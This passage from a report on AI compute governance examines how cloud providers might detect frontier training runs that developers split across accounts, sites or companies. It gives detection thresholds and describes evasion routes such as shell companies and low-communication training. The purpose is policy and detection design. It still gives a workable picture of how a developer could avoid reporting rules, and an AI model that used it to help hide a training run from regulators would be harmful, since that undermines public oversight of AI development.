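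Such proofs work better for cloud customers than for data center operators under inspection, because NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A customer can't easily carry out such an attack on servers in the provider's building, but an operator has the servers in its own. An inspector would also have to trust certificates from NVIDIA and the processor's manufacturer, which may be hard for a government that considers the United States a rival.

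A proof also covers only the machines that take part. A customer could provide valid proofs for 900 servers while training a model on another 100. If all 1,000 are on the same bill, the provider can see that 100 are missing from the proofs. If the customer rents the other 100 under a different name or from another company, neither the proofs nor the provider's bill would show that they exist.

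## Can providers link a training run split across accounts, regions or companies?

If a developer trains one model through several accounts or companies, each set of records may show only part of the run.

Banks face a similar problem. In the United States, they have to report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so some customers make several smaller deposits instead, a practice known as structuring. Seferis and Fist call the AI equivalent compute structuring. A developer splits or alters a workload so that no part of it triggers a reporting rule. They distinguish three forms:

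- **Splitting in time:** the developer runs a series of smaller jobs, each of which continues training the model from the previous one.
- **Splitting across places:** several accounts, regions or companies train copies of the same model at the same time and exchange updates.
- **Disguise:** the developer makes training look like other work.

Unlike separate cash deposits at a bank, the parts of a training run depend on one another, which makes them easier to link. The developer has to move the partly trained model from one job to the next, or send updates between sites, and either kind of transfer can leave a record.

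### Adding up the parts

In their detection method, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run, and that these providers verify their customers' identities, measure their workloads, and report large ones to each other or to a central body. They also assume that the developer wants its model within about 18 months. They accept that a developer could still train a model in secret, but would consider it safe enough if this took three years or more, because other models would have overtaken the hidden one by then.

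The first algorithm labels an individual job "training" if the customer declares it to be training, or if it exceeds three thresholds at once: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between nodes. A job that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training". The suggested bandwidth threshold is the speed of the best GPU connections, so even a small job on modern servers could get this second label.

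The second algorithm therefore has to do most of the narrowing. It takes all of a customer's jobs that could be training and examines every time interval in three steps:

1. Add up the operations of jobs that ran one after another.
2. Add up the operations of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. Add up both kinds together.

If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the average rate is too high, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.

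The limit on the rate is there to catch splitting in time. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a frontier run would need three or four years to stay below it. For a threshold of 10^26 operations and three years, that gives:

rate limit = 10^26 operations ÷ 95 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

About 3,100 H100s running at 34% of peak speed reach the rate limit. If a developer divides a 90-day run on 38,000 H100s into 100 jobs, each job takes less than a day and performs only 10^24 operations, but it still runs at 12 times the limit, and so would shorter jobs.

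The rate limit would also catch many harmless customers. A company that trained a model on 3,200 H100s for one day would exceed the limit, even though the run would use only about 9 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

The threshold for total operations would need regular revision too. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, 3.7 × 10^24 operations would train a model that takes 10^26 today.

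### Where the method could fail

Seferis and Fist ran no experiment, so their argument depends on its assumptions. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the argument also depends on each provider recognizing training on its own machines.

The assumption about identity can easily fail. The second algorithm adds up jobs separately for each customer, so if a developer rents machines through three companies it owns, and nobody connects them, their jobs are never added together. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes making providers responsible for noticing when one entity poses as several customers, and says they probably do this already to stop customers from getting around their terms of service. Providers can easily find accounts that share a credit card, but they would have much more trouble connecting a separate company with its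 own bank account and staff to its owner.

A provider could instead compare all suspicious jobs with each other, whichever customers ran them, but this could produce many false links. A thousand jobs form 499,500 pairs, so if only 0.1% of unrelated pairs appeared connected, the provider would have about 500 false links to investigate.

Missing reports cause a different error, an undercount. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations uses five providers equally and one of them doesn't report. A central body would count 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. It could allow for gaps by using a lower threshold, but it would then have to carry out more inspections. If nobody shares records, each provider sees what looks like a separate run of 2 × 10^25 operations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests looking at how much data a cluster exchanges and with which IP addresses,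 but says detection is likely to be difficult unless providers share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats that warning.

The method would also flag large honest customers. The laboratory with 100,000 B300s in the earlier example performs 10^26 operations about every 15 days. The second algorithm would mark it for inspection almost permanently, even if it trained only small models, because the algorithm doesn't check whether a job continues an earlier one. It therefore identifies customers with a lot of hardware, which the provider already knows from billing records. Storage records could help by showing whether a job loaded a previous job's checkpoint.

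Splitting a run in time is probably the easier form to detect, despite these problems. A developer in a hurry needs a very large cluster for every part, and few customers have one. But passing a model from one job to the next is weak evidence of a split run, because fine-tuning jobs also begin by loading an existing model.

### Can disguise only add activity?

Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can't evade their thresholds by disguising a training run, because disguise can only add activity. The developer can run other work alongside the training, but can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs.

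This argument works well for total operations. It is reasonable for speed, since a developer can lower the rate at one site only by waiting longer or using more sites. It is much weaker for bandwidth, because the amount of communication depends on the training method, and researchers have been reducing it for years for reasons unrelated to regulation.

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site starts with the same model and trains it separately for many steps. It then sends the difference between its new weights and the old ones. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again. The average traffic is:

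traffic per site = size of the update ÷ (steps between exchanges × length of a step)

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the update takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If each step takes 10 seconds:

- an exchange at every step needs 14 GB per second, or 112 gigabits per second
- an exchange every 500 steps needs 0.028 GB per second, or about 0.2 gigabits per second

A steady 112 gigabits per second between two distant sites would be hard to overlook. The lower figure is about the same as the text traffic of the large chatbot in the earlier billing example, so the volume would no longer stand out, though the exchanges would still occur regularly, once every 83 minutes.

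Seferis and Fist anticipated this objection. They answer that even after a 1,000-fold reduction, a frontier model would still send a lot of traffic at regular intervals, and that a training job normally doesn't need to exchange data with the outside world. Larger models do send more data. With one trillion parameters and steps of 7.5 seconds, each site would send 2 TB about once an hour, or 4.3 gigabits per second on average. But that is only about 1% of one 400-gigabit link, and honest customers also move training data, checkpoints and backups between sites.

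The intervals may not be obvious either. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one at every step. A provider would see a fairly steady stream instead of a burst every hour. The stream still has a recognizable pattern, because every site exchanges data with the same central program, which runs on ordinary processors.

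Updates can also be smaller than 2 bytes per parameter, and some can go missing. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fiber and found that 5 bits per value were enough for a small task. That would cut the traffic in the example by about two thirds. Missing 2% of the exchanges did little harm, so detection shouldn't rely on a perfectly regular pattern. The main test used a network with only 22,000 parameters, and the language-model runs covered only early training, so these numbers may not apply to a full frontier run.

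These methods make it difficult to set the second algorithm's threshold for how much shared data links two jobs. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For the 70-billion-parameter example, the multiplication would give 109,000 TB over 90 days, and a thousandth of that is 109 TB. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would produce 218 TB, only twice the threshold. A company that copied a 110 TB dataset to another region would also exceed it.

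But low-communication training hardly affects the other thresholds. If a developer divided a run of 10^26 operations among 20 sites, each would still perform 5 × 10^24, five times the level at which Seferis and Fist would examine a job. The provider at each site would know that a customer might be training a model, but it would lack good evidence that the 20 jobs belonged together.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails when the parts of a model can train with almost no exchange of data. Researchers have tried this by training the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combining them afterwards. Seferis and Fist doubt that the results would carry over to frontier models.

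### How large are low-communication runs now?

The low-communication experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used models of up to 1 billion parameters. Developers have since trained much larger ones.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. They repeatedly computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 48 A100 GPUs in five US data centers. That run split the model itself among individual GPUs rented from several providers, and trained at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one data center. It stopped after two days because of cost, so it was a demonstration of the method.

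| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 82% |

The operation counts for the last three runs were calculated with the usual rule. Covenant-72B used the most, about 1/210 of 10^26 operations. *DiLoCoX* (2025) also reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second network.

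Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method can produce a useful large model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing among four answers. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers had rarely tested models trained this way after fine-tuning. Lidin and colleagues tested their chat model, which nearly matched K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size, on MMLU but scored 64% on grade-school math problems, compared with K2's 79%.

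Splitting a run also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5, so a $165 million run would cost about $250 million. The loss may be smaller for some systems. Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and found almost no difference in quality between using one group of chips and using eight.

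Sources disagree about how soon such runs could matter for regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods continue to scale. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based runs were about a thousandth the size of frontier runs. The internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted that these networks could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

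Epoch AI's argument is about networks that pool many small contributors' machines. A wealthy developer that rented five or ten large clusters would need to find far fewer chips and could use better connections. Cost and the risk of discovery might discourage such a developer more than any technical obstacle would.

Fewer than ten companies can host an entire frontier training run, but many smaller providers could host a twentieth of one. To cover split runs, a reporting system would have to include these smaller providers too.

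### What can one provider link?

Heim and colleagues think it is fairly easy for a provider to link the parts of a training run split across its own data centers, but hard to link parts split across companies. The table lists the reasons.

| Clue | Within one provider | Across providers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and ownership | Can compare all its accounts | A common body has to match identities |
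| Staff logins | Can compare IP addresses and devices | Each provider has only its own logins |
| Shared storage | Can see that two accounts use the same files | Each sees transfers to an outside address |
| Traffic between sites | Can measure both ends | Each measures one end |
| Starts, stops and restarts | Can compare the times directly | Providers have to pool the times |

A provider can combine these clues even when the names on the accounts differ. Suppose two customers have never shared a payment card, but someone logs in to both accounts from the same laptop. Their GPU clusters exchange about 140 GB every 83 minutes, and one cluster loads the other's checkpoint after a failure. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, since a contractor may work for two firms and partners may share a model. Together, these facts would justify asking both customers what they are doing.

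Two providers would need to share records to find the same connection. One might see 140 GB leave for an outside address at 2:00 and again at 3:23, while the other sees 140 GB arrive at those times. Encryption wouldn't hide the match. A single match would mean little, but dozens in a row would be hard to explain as coincidence. A steady stream would have fewer distinctive times to compare. Nobody seems to have tested this matching on real provider records.

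Sometimes a third company holds the data that links a training run's participants. Covenant-72B's participants didn't hide their work, but they shared updates by uploading them to Cloudflare's storage service, where the other participants downloaded them. A participant's host would therefore have seen traffic to a storage company, not to the other participants' machines.

The compression ratio that Lidin and colleagues report implies that each participant uploaded about 2 GB per round and downloaded up to 37 GB. (These transfers would take longer than 70 seconds at the stated limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, so the limits may have applied to each GPU.) A provider that counted only outgoing data would have missed most of this traffic. The repeated downloads would have been easier to notice than the uploads, and the storage company's records could have shown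 which machines fetched the same files.

A central body could start with the largest jobs and collect their dates, estimated operations, and the volume and destinations of their outside traffic, without needing every provider's full logs. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' legal names with identifiers to protect privacy. Each customer would need the same identifier at every provider, so someone would still have to check who each customer was. Seferis and Fist expect the main obstacle to be political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure. They also think providers might voluntarily exchange key information before such an agreement.

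### Ordinary reasons for using several sites

A regulator couldn't treat every divided run as an attempt to avoid a rule. Epoch AI notes that securing 10 gigawatts of power in one place is difficult, so a company might spread a very large run over ten one-gigawatt sites. Microsoft and Google are building connected data centers that would make this possible.

Hardware failures are another reason to split a training run. Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. A conventional system that could continue with fewer chips when some failed spent 58% of its capacity on useful work. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%. Their system can also combine different generations of chips and use spare chips in distant locations for part of a run. In one experiment, temporarily quadrupling the number of groups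 cut training time by 38%.

Large developers also buy computing from several companies. Heim and colleagues mention Anthropic's partnerships with both AWS and Google Cloud. Using two providers, or sending regular traffic between them, is therefore weak evidence of structuring. An honest developer could list all the sites involved when it declares a training run. Each provider could then confirm its own share, and a central body could add up the operations without having to work out which sites were connected.
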